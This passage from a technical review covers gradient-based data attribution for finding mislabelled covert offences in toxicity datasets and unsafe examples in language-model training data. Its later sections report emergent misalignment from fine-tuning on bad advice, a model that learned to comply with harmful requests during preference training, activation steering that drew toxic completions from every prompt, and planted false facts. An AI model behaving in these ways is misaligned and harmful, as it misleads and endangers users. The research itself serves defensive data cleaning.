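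When the query and the training message are both labelled "harmless", each error is the predicted probability of offence. A training message therefore ranks high for a given query if the student gives it a high probability of offence despite its label, and if the two messages affect the student's parameters in similar ways. Training loss measures only how far the student's prediction is from the label, while comparing the student's internal representations, or embeddings, measures only how similar the messages are.

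### How many offences the ranking found

Han and Tsvetkov compared the gradient product with both of these partial scores and with influence functions. The table shows how many covert offences a reviewer would find in each successive block of 500 messages. The chance figures assume the reviewer reads at random from the 10,000 messages labelled harmless.

| Method | 1–500 | 501–1,000 | 1,001–1,500 | 1,501–2,000 | Total |
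|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Embedding similarity | 162 | 141 | 142 | 125 | 570 |
| Training loss | 267 | 197 | 170 | 141 | 775 |
| Influence function | 259 | 213 | 175 | 159 | 806 |
| Gradient product | 290 | 273 | 214 | 184 | 961 |

When messages were ranked by the gradient product, 58% of the first 500 were covert offences. The figure for the fourth 500 was 37%, still nearly twice the rate from reading messages at random. After 2,000 messages, the reviewer would have found just under half of the covert offences. Covert offences would still make up about 13% of the remaining 8,000 messages.

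Ranking messages by training loss needs no queries, yet it found only 23 fewer offences in the first 500 messages. The gap widened to 76 in the next block and reached 186 over the whole 2,000. Someone with time to read only 500 messages would gain little from collecting queries.

Some of the gap may come from the choice of checkpoints rather than the queries, because the gradient product used three checkpoints and the loss apparently came from the final model. On images, the loss at an early checkpoint detected much better than the loss at the end of training. Han and Tsvetkov tested neither the early loss nor self-influence, so it is uncertain whether using known offences works better than these simpler scores.

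The comparison with influence functions has a similar problem. Han and Tsvetkov ran 3,000 iterations of LiSSA with a scaling factor of 100 million. LiSSA divides the Hessian by this factor, so the iterations would change a direction's share of the score much only if its curvature were in the tens of thousands. Unless the student's loss was that steeply curved, their influence function was close to a gradient product on the final model alone, and TracIn may have found 155 more offences mainly because it also used two earlier checkpoints.

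### Correcting the labels or flipping them

Finding offences is useful only if the corrected data produce a better classifier. Han and Tsvetkov retrained the student in two ways. In one, they corrected the labels of the covert offences near the top of the list, as a reviewer would after reading it. In the other, they changed every label near the top to "offensive", which requires no reading. The table shows what percentage of each kind of test message the retrained student classified correctly.

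| Labels changed before retraining | Covert offences | Harmless messages | Overt offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 99.6 | 97.2 |
| Gradient product, top 500 corrected | 10.4 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| Gradient product, top 500 flipped | 14.6 | 97.6 | 98.4 |
| Gradient product, top 2,000 corrected | 37.5 | 97.6 | 98.0 |
| Gradient product, top 2,000 flipped | 51.1 | 87.6 | 99.5 |
| Training loss, top 2,000 corrected | 26.7 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
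| Training loss, top 2,000 flipped | 41.5 | 85.2 | 99.4 |
| All 2,000 covert offences corrected | 76.0 | 94.8 | 98.2 |

The improvement from correcting labels was roughly proportional to the number of errors corrected. The gradient product found 48% of the errors, and correcting them gave 49% of the improvement from correcting every error. Training loss found 39% of the errors, and correcting those gave 34% of the improvement. So a better ranking helped mostly by finding more errors, whatever kind of covert offence they were.

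Flipping the top 2,000 labels corrected 961 errors and introduced 1,039 new ones. Compared with the student trained after correction, the student trained on the flipped labels recognised 13.6 percentage points more of the covert offences, but it wrongly flagged 12.4% of harmless messages, up from 2.4%. The test set has equal numbers of both kinds, which makes this trade-off look better than it would on a real platform. If 200 of 10,000 messages were covert offences and the rest were harmless, the flipped model would catch about 27 more offences than the corrected one and wrongly flag about 980 more harmless messages.

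Han and Tsvetkov considered flipping because crowd workers' labels for covert offences are expensive and sometimes unreliable. They warned that flipping could worsen results on harmless messages, but their headline improvement, from 1% to "up-to 51%", comes from flipping. If the classifier removes messages automatically, the 37.5% from correction is more relevant.

Even with all 2,000 label errors corrected, the student missed 24% of the covert offences, and the share of harmless messages it flagged rose from 0.4% before any correction to 5.2%.

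### Fewer queries, different targets

Han and Tsvetkov repeated the search five times, using only 20 queries each time. The gradient product found an average of 289 offences in the top 500 and 962 in the top 2,000, practically the same as with 100 queries. The 95% confidence interval for the top 2,000 was ±4.4, compared with ±44.5 for embedding similarity. The training loss had an interval of zero, so these intervals reflect the choice of queries and not variation between training runs.

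This helps anyone with few known cases, but it also suggests that the choice of queries hardly matters. The combined ranking may mostly reflect something common to covert offences in this pool, such as how hard it was for the model to fit the label "harmless" to each one.

The individual matches are consistent with that. For a demeaning remark about women, the top match by gradient product was a remark about gay people, while embedding similarity returned an inoffensive question on the same subject, about sexual harassment. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a language model, where similarity search retrieved examples on the same topic and gradients found examples that the model's behaviour was sensitive to. A platform therefore can't rely on gradient products to find insults against one group from queries about that group, but a moderator looking for unfamiliar kinds of insult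 may prefer them.

The paper's boldest claim, that a handful of examples can surface "orders of magnitude more disguised offenses", also depends on the small number of queries. With 100 queries, the top 2,000 messages contained 9.6 times as many offences as there were queries, just short of one order of magnitude. With 20 queries, the ratio was 48. But reading 2,000 messages at random would also have turned up 400 offences, which is 20 times the smaller number of queries. A fairer measure of the method is its improvement over random reading, which was 2.9 times for the top 500 and 2.4 times for the top 2,000.

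### Rarer offences and uncertain labels

One in five "harmless" messages in the pool was a covert offence, far more than a typical platform would have. Sap and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 4% of online content is toxic at all, and covert offences are only part of that. The next table applies the gradient product's results to a pool of 10,000 messages in which 2% are covert offences, using the same cut-offs and assuming that the score separates covert offences from harmless messages equally well.

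| Cut-off | Offences found at 20% | Precision at 20% | Offences found at 2% | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original top 500 | 290 of 500 | 58% | 29 of 286 | 10% |
| Original top 2,000 | 961 of 2,000 | 48% | 96 of 1,369 | 7% |

The ranking would still beat reading messages at random, by a factor of five at the stricter cut-off, but the reviewer would read about nine harmless messages for every offence. The actual result could be better or worse, because a student trained on fewer wrong labels would learn something slightly different.

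The corpus may also have made the search easier. By a rough count, 14 of the 20 randomly chosen covert offences that Han and Tsvetkov print are jokes, and Sap and colleagues took nearly 14,000 of their posts from Reddit forums for offensive jokes. If the harmless posts contained fewer jokes, a student could partly recognise an offence by its joke format. That wouldn't help it find offences in ordinary conversation.

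Whether a message counts as a covert offence depends on the annotators. Sap and colleagues collected three judgements for each post, and pairs of annotators agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51. Of the annotators, 82% were White, and all were from the United States or Canada. They judged whether a post could be offensive to anyone, which is a broad question.

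Agreement was better on the covert offences that Han and Tsvetkov selected. Among those with more than one judgement, 12.6% were not unanimously judged offensive. Unanimous labels can still be questionable. One of the 20 printed examples seems to be a customer's account of being questioned about their ethnicity at a bank, which reports an insult rather than making one. A reviewer working from the ranked list would need a rule for messages like this.

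### What later work took up

In *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing* (2021), Nario, Lees and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw reused the data selection method but not the gradient ranking. They selected comments on news sites that had low Perspective scores but that some earlier raters had called attacks on an identity group. New raters judged these comments covertly offensive in 38.1% of ratings and not offensive in 49.7%.

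Instructions made a large difference to the ratings. In an early trial, 43% of raters missed a plainly worded insult. Adding two questions cut this share to 5%. The questions prompted raters to think about offensive words and about communities a comment might target. Raters still overlooked many stereotypes and veiled threats.

Nario and colleagues then trained a BERT model on about 48,000 of the comments. Its AUROC for covert offences was 0.59 on held-out news comments but 0.78 on posts selected from Sap and colleagues' corpus much as Han and Tsvetkov had done. The two test sets use different definitions of a covert offence, but the gap is another reason to expect weaker results outside the Sap corpus. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) tested a newer architecture, but its best model reached only 0.607 on the news comments.

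*Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) is the closest extension of the search itself, and it uses embeddings instead of gradients. The researchers used GPT-4o and two human experts to create 500 trusted messages, half of them harmful. For each message that a BERT classifier got wrong, they searched the training messages whose labels matched the wrong prediction and found the 10 or 20 with the most similar embeddings. Restricting the search by label serves the same purpose as Han and Tsvetkov's wrongly labelled queries. Almohaimeed and colleagues then tried deleting the training messages they found, having GPT-4o relabel them, and adding more veiled paraphrases of them.

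Almohaimeed and colleagues trained on four general hate-speech datasets and tested on three datasets of implicit hate, with mixed results. With one training set, deletion raised recall on an implicit-hate test from 6.4% to 64%, but it removed 8,343 of the 16,907 training messages. The advertised gain of 12.9 points in F1 matches the largest gain for any single pair of datasets. The best variant for each training set gained about 2 to 10 points on average across the three tests. They also chose the number of rounds of deletion by inspecting the results, which may make the gains look larger. On general hate speech, relabelling often lowered F1, in one case from 0.76 to 0.66.

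Neither group tested gradient products, so the main finding of 2020 still rests on one corpus and one student architecture. *DATE-LM* (2025) found that cosine-based scores detected toxic training data for language models more reliably than plain gradient products, which is some evidence that a different scaling would have worked better. Some faults in a classifier may not be traceable to individual messages. When *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) investigated why a hate-speech classifier misjudged tweets in African-American English, ranking the training examples helped little.

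### The end of the Perspective API

Researchers can no longer reproduce the original labels by sending the same messages to Perspective. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without fixed version numbers or a public list of changes. When another team rescored a standard set of text prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A student model trained on new labels would therefore copy a different classifier.

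According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will also close after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which could still provide labels for a student model.

A new collection of messages will need another classifier to copy. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published, and that the model behind OpenAI's moderation service can change while the name stays the same. Anyone who copies such a service should keep the labels it returned and the date of each request. A platform that trains its own classifier and saves the checkpoints can compute the gradient products directly, without training a student model.

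## Searching language-model training data for unsafe examples

Unlike a classifier, which can only fail to recognise an insult, a language model can produce one. When it does, its developer wants to know which training texts made that output more likely. Developers can still use gradient products to rank the texts, but the ranking is harder to get right than it is for a classifier.

A language model writes one token at a time, so its loss on a training reply is a sum of losses, one for each token. The gradient is a sum too. If $g_j(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on token $j$, the gradient product of two texts covers every pairing of their tokens:

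$$g(z)\cdot g(z')=\sum_j\sum_k g_j(z)\cdot g_k(z')$$

A 200-token training reply and a 50-token query form 10,000 token pairs. If five tokens in each text make it harmful, only 25 of those pairs contain two harmful tokens.

The training data also have no class label to correct, so a reviewer who finds an unsafe reply has to delete it, rewrite it or change how it is used in training. The query is now a prompt with an unsafe reply, and the suspect training examples are its proponents, as they were for the wrongly labelled queries in the 2020 toxicity study.

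### Neutral words in unsafe replies

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, a revision of earlier work on the DABUF method, explains why comparing gradients can easily miss unsafe tokens. A few critical tokens make a text unsafe. The rest are neutral tokens that any fluent text needs, such as common function words or harmless facts, and their gradients add noise to the comparison.

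Suppose a gradient has only two entries, one for general fluency and one for harm. The query is an unsafe reply with gradient (9, 3).

| Training reply | Gradient | Product with query | Cosine with query | Product with cleaned query (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and unsafe | (2, 3) | 27 | 0.79 | 9 |
| Long and harmless | (12, 0) | 108 | 0.95 | 0 |

Removing the neutral part of the query helps here, but correcting for gradient length does not, because the harmless reply ranks first by both the gradient product and cosine similarity.

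The paper's remedy, Denoised Representation Attribution (DRA), reduces this noise in both the training texts and the unsafe queries before comparing them. It works with gradients or with hidden states, the model's internal representations of a text. In tests on finding jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) and detecting gender bias, DRA improved on existing attribution methods and beat the best previous detectors, most of which were moderation classifiers. Those classifiers take a lot of computation to train and recognise only the kinds of harm their makers defined in advance, whereas an attribution search needs only a small set of examples of the harm.

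### Scoring tokens instead of documents

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem with influence functions. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on a billion tokens of web text. They averaged the gradients of many toxic completions to form the query, because no single completion covers every kind of toxicity. They approximated the inverse Hessian with EK-FAC, removed the documents with the highest scores and retrained the model from scratch.

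Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them lowered it by 33%, but perplexity rose by 21%. An ordinary classifier did much better. When Coalson and colleagues removed the documents that Detoxify rated as toxic, the share of prompts that drew a toxic completion fell from 56% to 30%. (Detoxify also graded the completions, so this is a best case for the filter.)

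The high-scoring documents often contained common words and punctuation that had nothing to do with toxicity. Coalson and colleagues therefore changed both the search and what they did with its results:

1. Average the gradients of the toxic completions and subtract the average for a set of harmless ones, so that whatever the two sets share cancels out. In the example above, this would turn the query (9, 3) into (0, 3).
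2. Use this difference to score every training token separately.
3. Rank the documents by how many of their tokens score in the top 1% overall, and by the sum of those scores.
4. Work down the ranking and flag these tokens, along with the token on either side of each, until 2% of all tokens have a flag.
5. Train a model on the full data, but penalise it for giving the flagged tokens a high probability.

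With $\bar g$ for an average loss gradient, the score of token $j$ is

$$S_j(z)=(\bar g_{\text{toxic}}-\bar g_{\text{harmless}})^\top H^{-1}g_j(z)$$

The table gives results for Pythia-1B. Each percentage is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic. The middle column uses a second classifier, built to recognise stereotypes and other implicit toxicity, on the same completions.

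| Method | Toxic, by Detoxify | Implicitly toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.1% | 56.3% | 18.7 |
| Removing documents that Detoxify rates as toxic | 35.7% | 41.0% | 18.6 |
| Fine-tuning on human preferences | 43.3% | 40.6% | 19.1 |
| Steering the output with a reward model | 13.8% | 27.8% | – |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23.0% | 22.2 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity by a factor of 9 on the first measure and 2.4 on the second, so covert offences were again harder to reduce. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the influence scores, because IF-Guide penalises toxic tokens while the filter only removes documents. A fair test of the ranking would apply the same penalty to tokens chosen by a classifier.

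The penalty made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Applying it during further training of an existing model largely avoided this problem. Perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, and the share of prompts with a toxic completion still fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3.

An experiment by Coalson and colleagues suggests that their models learned to suppress toxic text but can still write it, although they describe the models as never having learned toxic representations. They estimated a direction in the model's final layer that separates toxic prompts from harmless ones. When they pushed the model's activations the opposite way, every prompt produced a toxic completion.

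### Unsafe replies hidden in ordinary chat

*DATE-LM* is a benchmark that compares gradient methods with moderation classifiers. It fine-tunes three language models on 10,000 harmless conversations mixed with unsafe examples from one of three safety datasets (97 from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-response or 70 from JailbreakBench). Another 10 to 30 unsafe examples from the same dataset serve as queries. Less than 1% of the training data is unsafe, so a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.01.

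In a second version of the test, the training data also contained 66 to 121 safe replies to harmful prompts, many of them refusals. Developers add such examples to make a model safer. The table gives AUPRC averaged over the three datasets, first without these safe replies and then with them.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 0.522 / 0.326 | 0.550 / 0.302 | 0.371 / 0.234 |
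| Gradient cosine | 0.584 / 0.466 | 0.686 / 0.510 | 0.567 / 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.704 / 0.515 | 0.695 / 0.481 | 0.627 / 0.372 |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 0.571 / 0.313 | 0.609 / 0.334 | – |
| Embedding similarity | 0.672 / 0.498 | 0.759 / 0.597 | 0.989 / 0.585 |

WildGuard, an open classifier that judges prompts and replies, scored 0.827 without the safe replies and 0.817 with them. No gradient method matched it on average in either version. But OpenAI's moderation service, also a classifier, scored 0.269 and 0.253, below every gradient method on the 1B models.

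The gradient methods did much worse when the safe replies were included, because they ranked many of those replies among the most suspicious examples. On JailbreakBench, every gradient method scored almost perfectly on the 1B models without the safe replies, but none exceeded 0.60 with them. A developer who deleted the top-ranked examples would lose some that teach the model to refuse. All the gradient scores came from a single checkpoint, so the benchmark doesn't test whether TracIn's sum over checkpoints would have helped.

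The choice of query mattered even more. The main results used unsafe replies from the safety datasets as queries. With the model's own unsafe replies instead, the AUPRC of the gradient methods on JailbreakBench fell from about 1 to between 0.002 and 0.007. The benchmark's creators attribute this to noisy gradients, but noise would scatter the unsafe examples through the list and give a score of about 0.007. Four of the five methods scored 0.004 or less, which is roughly the lowest possible AUPRC with 70 unsafe examples among 10,070, so most of the unsafe examples must have been near the bottom. Something in the model's own replies seems to have made the methods rank unsafe examples below safe ones.

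The simpler scores are faster to compute. On one A6000 graphics card, gradient products for Llama-3.2-1B took 1.25 hours, LESS 2.5 hours and EK-FAC 12 hours. For the 8B model, gradient products took 8 hours and LESS 9, while fine-tuning took about 24. EK-FAC needed too much memory and computation to run on that model.

Embedding similarity needs no gradients, and on the 8B model it identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly when there were no safe replies it could mistake for them. Several recent methods also use the model's internal representations instead of its parameter gradients. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* criticises parameter gradients as noisy and computationally demanding, and uses gradients of the internal representations. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the individual query examples with a direction inside the model that represents a concept.

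Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* uses a probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activations, to identify training examples linked to a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced. During preference training, the language model OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the examples the probe identified and retraining the model significantly reduced this behaviour.

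### Does removing the suspects make the model safer?

A detector can be good at recognising unsafe text without finding the examples that changed the model most. *DATE-LM* also tests whether detectors find those examples, by removing the 30 most suspicious examples and retraining, without the added safe replies. GPT-4o graded the retrained models' answers to harmful prompts, and the table gives the percentage that received the worst grade.

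| Model and unsafe data | None added | Added, none removed | WildGuard's top 30 removed | LESS's top 30 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, ToxicChat | 4.7 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Pythia-1B, XSTest | 62.0 | 74.0 | 80.0 | 58.0 |
| Pythia-1B, JailbreakBench | 33.3 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ToxicChat | 11.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, XSTest | 52.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
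| Llama-3.2-1B, JailbreakBench | 47.3 | 52.7 | 49.3 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ToxicChat | 32.0 | 40.7 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 62.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 56.0 | 60.0 | 58.7 | 55.3 |

LESS did better than WildGuard in all nine rows, and also better than the two other methods tested. This is surprising because LESS was worse at detection, but the individual figures are noisy. On ToxicChat, the 8B model gave fewer of the worst answers after LESS's removals (22.7%) than when it had not been trained on the unsafe examples (32.0%), even though at least 67 of the 97 unsafe examples were still in the training data. On JailbreakBench, Pythia-1B got worse after the removals. The percentages are all multiples of 1/150 or 1/50, which suggests 10 to 30 test prompts with five answers each.

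False facts provide cleaner evidence that gradients can find the causes of a language model's behaviour. *DATE-LM* took facts about 20 entities and replaced the right answer with a wrong one in half of the training examples, for instance changing Italy to Canada. It then used prompts that drew the false answer as queries, removed the ten highest-ranked training examples for each entity and retrained the model. After removals based on gradient cosine, Llama-3.1-8B gave the false answer to only 1% of the prompts, compared with 20% for embedding similarity, 27% for keyword search and 33% for the plain gradient product.

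Gradients can identify influential examples in a language model, but the scaling matters a great deal. The advantage over embedding similarity was smaller on Pythia-1B, where gradient cosine left 12.7% and embedding similarity left 13.3%. Choosing useful training data is a different task, and LESS did no better at it than random selection on the benchmark's tests of knowledge, maths and reasoning.

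### Answer format and meaning

Xia and colleagues, who developed LESS, believed that gradient similarity picks out examples that need the same reasoning skills. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* by varying the task and the answer format separately.

They took five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school maths, science and the output of computer programs. They rewrote the questions of each one in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

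- a binary judgement, such as true/false or yes/no
- a choice of four options, with labels such as A–D or 1–4
- JSON, a structured data format

This gave 35 datasets. Kim and colleagues computed gradients for 64 examples from each, using only the answer tokens. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples from the two. They left out the word-embedding gradients so that datasets couldn't look alike merely because their answers used the same words.

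Gradients of single examples are noisy, which makes two datasets look less alike than they are. Kim and colleagues correct for this by dividing the average cosine between datasets $A$ and $B$ by a measure of how consistent each one is internally:

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

Here $c_A$ is the average cosine between different examples within $A$. If the averages within the two datasets are 0.25 and 0.16 and the average between them is 0.08, the corrected value is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4.

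Datasets from different benchmarks, such as maths and trivia, had a corrected cosine of about 0.4 when their answer formats belonged to the same class, such as lettered options. When datasets came from the same benchmark but had different classes of format, such as lettered options and true/false, the cosine was about 0, no higher than for datasets that shared neither benchmark nor format class. The pattern held from early pretraining to the finished chat model, in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

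LESS also favoured training examples whose answers matched the format the target called for. For a multiple-choice target, it selected examples with single-letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool. For a target that called for step-by-step reasoning, it selected worked answers at 2.4 times their share.

A query consisting of an insult in a numbered list may return harmless numbered lists and miss the same insult in a joke. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a gradient search based on harmful examples selected lists, bullet points and maths questions. The near-perfect results on JailbreakBench are also consistent with matching by format, since *DATE-LM* suggests that the dataset's regular structure made its examples easy to find.

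But the experiment used no toxic text, and its formats differ more than those of two ordinary chat replies. Two trivia questions from the same benchmark may also have nothing in common except being trivia questions, so shared meaning would do little to make their gradients similar. In the false-fact experiment, by contrast, the query and the examples that caused the error shared a specific mistake, and gradient cosine was good at finding those examples.

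A sensible precaution is to match the harmless examples to the unsafe queries in format and topic before subtracting the harmless examples' average gradient, as IF-Guide does with its two sets of completions. Tests of the search should also include harmless texts in the same format as the unsafe ones, and unsafe texts in other formats.

### Which bad advice does the most damage?

Format matters less when every training example has the same one, as in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. They asked it 44 unrelated questions, ten times each, and another language model graded the answers. After fine-tuning on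 bad career advice, about 45% of the model's answers were misaligned, whereas more than 95% of the original model's answers were acceptable.

Their queries were the misaligned model's own answers, which had worked badly in *DATE-LM*. This time, they weighted each answer's gradient by its grade minus the average grade for that question. Good and bad answers to the same question therefore counted in opposite directions, which cancelled much of what they shared, such as being in English or giving advice. This weighting may be why the model's own answers worked here, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

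Paulo and colleagues scored the training examples with EK-FAC and with plain gradient cosine at the final checkpoint. They then removed a fifth of the career advice and retrained, with 12 runs per condition.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth, by WildGuard | about 45% |
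| Least harmful fifth, by WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores in this table come from EK-FAC, but gradient cosine did nearly as well with much less computation. Training loss and example length predicted very little. The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on separate tenths of the ranked data, misalignment generally increased with influence, from about 20 points below the result for a random tenth to about 20 points above it.

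Removing the most influential fifth of this dataset still left a badly misaligned model, and a developer who knew that all the advice was bad would delete all of it. A more realistic test mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. But removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left a slightly less misaligned model than removing WildGuard's top-ranked examples, because the bad advice EK-FAC picked did more damage. LESS showed a similar pattern after retraining in *DATE-LM*, but the EK-FAC result is firmer because it comes from 12 runs per condition.

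The rankings did not transfer well between models. Rankings from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, but between different models the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for careers and education. Filtering with another model's scores still helped, but generally less than using the model's own. Coalson and colleagues had more success with a substitute model, using Pythia-160M to choose toxic tokens for models several times larger with little loss of effect. Overtly toxic words may harm any model, while the effect of bad career advice may depend more on what the model has already learned. Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B initially took Coalson and colleagues 145 hours. Batching the gradients and using half-precision made the scoring about 2.5 times as fast, and also switching to Pythia-160M cut the time to 7.5 hours.

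Paulo and colleagues could not work out what the influential examples have in common. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Wrong and overconfident advice tended to be more influential, but the correlations were moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings also changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence.

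The published examples suggest that the most influential replies give more absurd advice. One of them tells a job seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer who asked for an advanced one. Part of the effect may be that training on the least influential examples is less effective at producing bad advice. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad advice on the original topic just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset.

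## Reviewing the ranked list and correcting the data

Someone with a ranked list still has to decide how much of it to read and what to do about the errors. A sensible order of work is:

1. Choose the score. Self-influence or the loss at an early checkpoint suits scattered errors. If annotators probably shared a misunderstanding, use checked examples of that mistake as queries.
2. Before training the model that will produce the scores, put wrong labels on a few dozen checked examples and keep a list of them. These planted errors help to estimate how many real errors the review misses.
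3. Rank the examples separately within each recorded class.
4. Take a batch from the top of every class, add some randomly chosen examples and shuffle them.
5. Show reviewers the example and the labelling rules, but hide the score and the recorded label. Let them answer "none of these" or "more than one".
6. Compare their answers with the recorded labels, send disagreements to a second reader and note how many errors the batch contained.
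7. Stop when the next error would cost more to find than its correction is worth.
8. Correct the errors, restore the planted labels, retrain, and test the new model on examples with checked labels.
9. Compute new scores and read another batch.

Hiding the score and label matters because a reviewer who knows that a message ranks third out of 10,000 will expect an error, while one who sees the old label may agree with it. The random examples make it harder for reviewers to guess that most of a batch is wrong.

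The second ranking can expose errors that the first one missed. Once reviewers have corrected most of a large group of identical mistakes, the model stops learning the mistake and the remaining cases stand out. George and colleagues describe detectors that work in rounds, training each new model on the data cleaned in the previous round.

### The cost of each error

If one reading takes time $c$, $r$ people read each example, and a share $P$ of the batch is wrong, then

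$$\text{time per error found}=\frac{c\,r}{P}$$

Suppose a platform has 10,000 messages, including 50 planted errors, and one person reads each message in 30 seconds. The figures below are invented.

| Messages read | Real errors in batch | Minutes per real error | Planted errors found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 200 | 1.3 | 20 |
| 501–1,000 | 100 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 1,001–1,500 | 60 | 4.2 | 36 |
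| 1,501–2,000 | 40 | 6.3 | 40 |

The platform should decide when to stop by looking at the time per error in the latest batch, rather than the average of 2.5 minutes over all four. The last batch took 6.3 minutes per error, and the next will probably take longer. If the platform thinks a correction is worth five minutes of work, it should stop after the third batch. Having three people read every message would triple all the times, and the platform should then stop after the first batch.

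The ranking method also affects how many examples a person has to check to find each error. On Food-101N, a dataset of food pictures from the web, Li and colleagues report that 72.6% of the examples removed by their label-swap audit had wrong labels, compared with 56.4% for the highest loss on the final model and 44.7% for confident learning. A person checking those lists would look at about 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2 pictures per error, respectively, compared with about 5.4 when checking pictures at random.

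### Planted errors and their limits

After 2,000 messages, the reviewer in the example has found 40 of the 50 planted errors. That suggests a recall of about 80%, so the 400 real errors found so far would be 80% of a total of 500, with 100 still to find. Fifty is a small sample, however, and the 95% confidence interval for the recall runs from about 67% to 89%, which puts the total between 450 and 600.

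The calculation also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Area under the margin, a detector that sums prediction gaps over training, uses a similar method to set its cut-off. Some training examples are assigned to an extra, made-up class, so their labels are certainly wrong, and their scores are used to choose the cut-off. George and colleagues point out that this works only if the added errors behave like the ones already in the data.

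Errors planted at random often don't resemble real labelling errors, because annotators make more mistakes on difficult examples. In CIFAR-10H, Li and colleagues found that 62% of the wrong labels, but only 10% of the correct ones, were on pictures where fewer than 90% of annotators had chosen the true class. Their audit of a fitted network found 11–18% of the errors on these difficult pictures and 39% of the errors on the rest, or 24% overall. If someone had planted errors on randomly chosen, correctly labelled pictures and the audit had found them at the same rates, it would have found about 37% of them, which would have overstated its recall on the real errors by about half.

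Planted errors are therefore more useful when they resemble real ones. A reviewer can read a first batch, count how often annotators confused each pair of classes, and plant errors in the same proportions on examples that look difficult. In a search for covert offences, the planted errors should be known covert offences labelled harmless, since changing the labels of obvious insults would test very little.

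Reading a random sample of the unread messages provides a check that doesn't depend on planted errors. If 100 errors remain among the 8,000 unread messages, a sample of 400 should contain about five. If it contains 15, the better estimate is 300 remaining errors, which puts the recall so far at 57%. However, this method takes a lot of reading when errors are rare, and the estimate is still rough.

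### Rare but correct examples

Liu and Pruthi note that a correctly labelled example can also have high self-influence if it is rare, because few other examples support its label. George and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to features from a pretrained image network and used TracIn to find the most suspicious picture in each class. For trucks in CIFAR-10, it was a close-up of the front of a truck, where most pictures show the whole vehicle. Among 10,000 animal pictures, the most suspicious included drawings of a cheetah and a wolf, and a picture of a coyote sitting in a bus. A person can quickly see that these labels are correct, but a program that deletes the top of the list would remove the pictures.

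Deleting the highest-scoring examples across the whole dataset harms small classes most. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 messages are labelled offensive, and 600 of them are among the 1,000 highest scores because the model has seen few messages like them. Deleting the top 1,000 would leave 400 offensive messages out of 9,000, so their share would fall from 10% to 4.4%. Deleting the top tenth of each class would keep it at 10%.

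In George and colleagues' benchmark, most detectors removed a larger share of the minority class than of the majority class. It is also unclear how well a score can separate errors from correct examples within a small class. *Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition* (2023) summarises two conflicting findings. In one study, mislabelled examples in small classes tended to have larger losses, while in another, neither the loss nor the model's confidence distinguished them from correct ones.

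Ranking within classes guarantees that somebody looks at every class and that no class disappears, but it does less for average accuracy. When George and colleagues filtered class by class, the test loss hardly changed on most datasets and was slightly better or slightly worse on the others. However, an average over the test set gives little weight to small classes, so it could miss any benefit to them.

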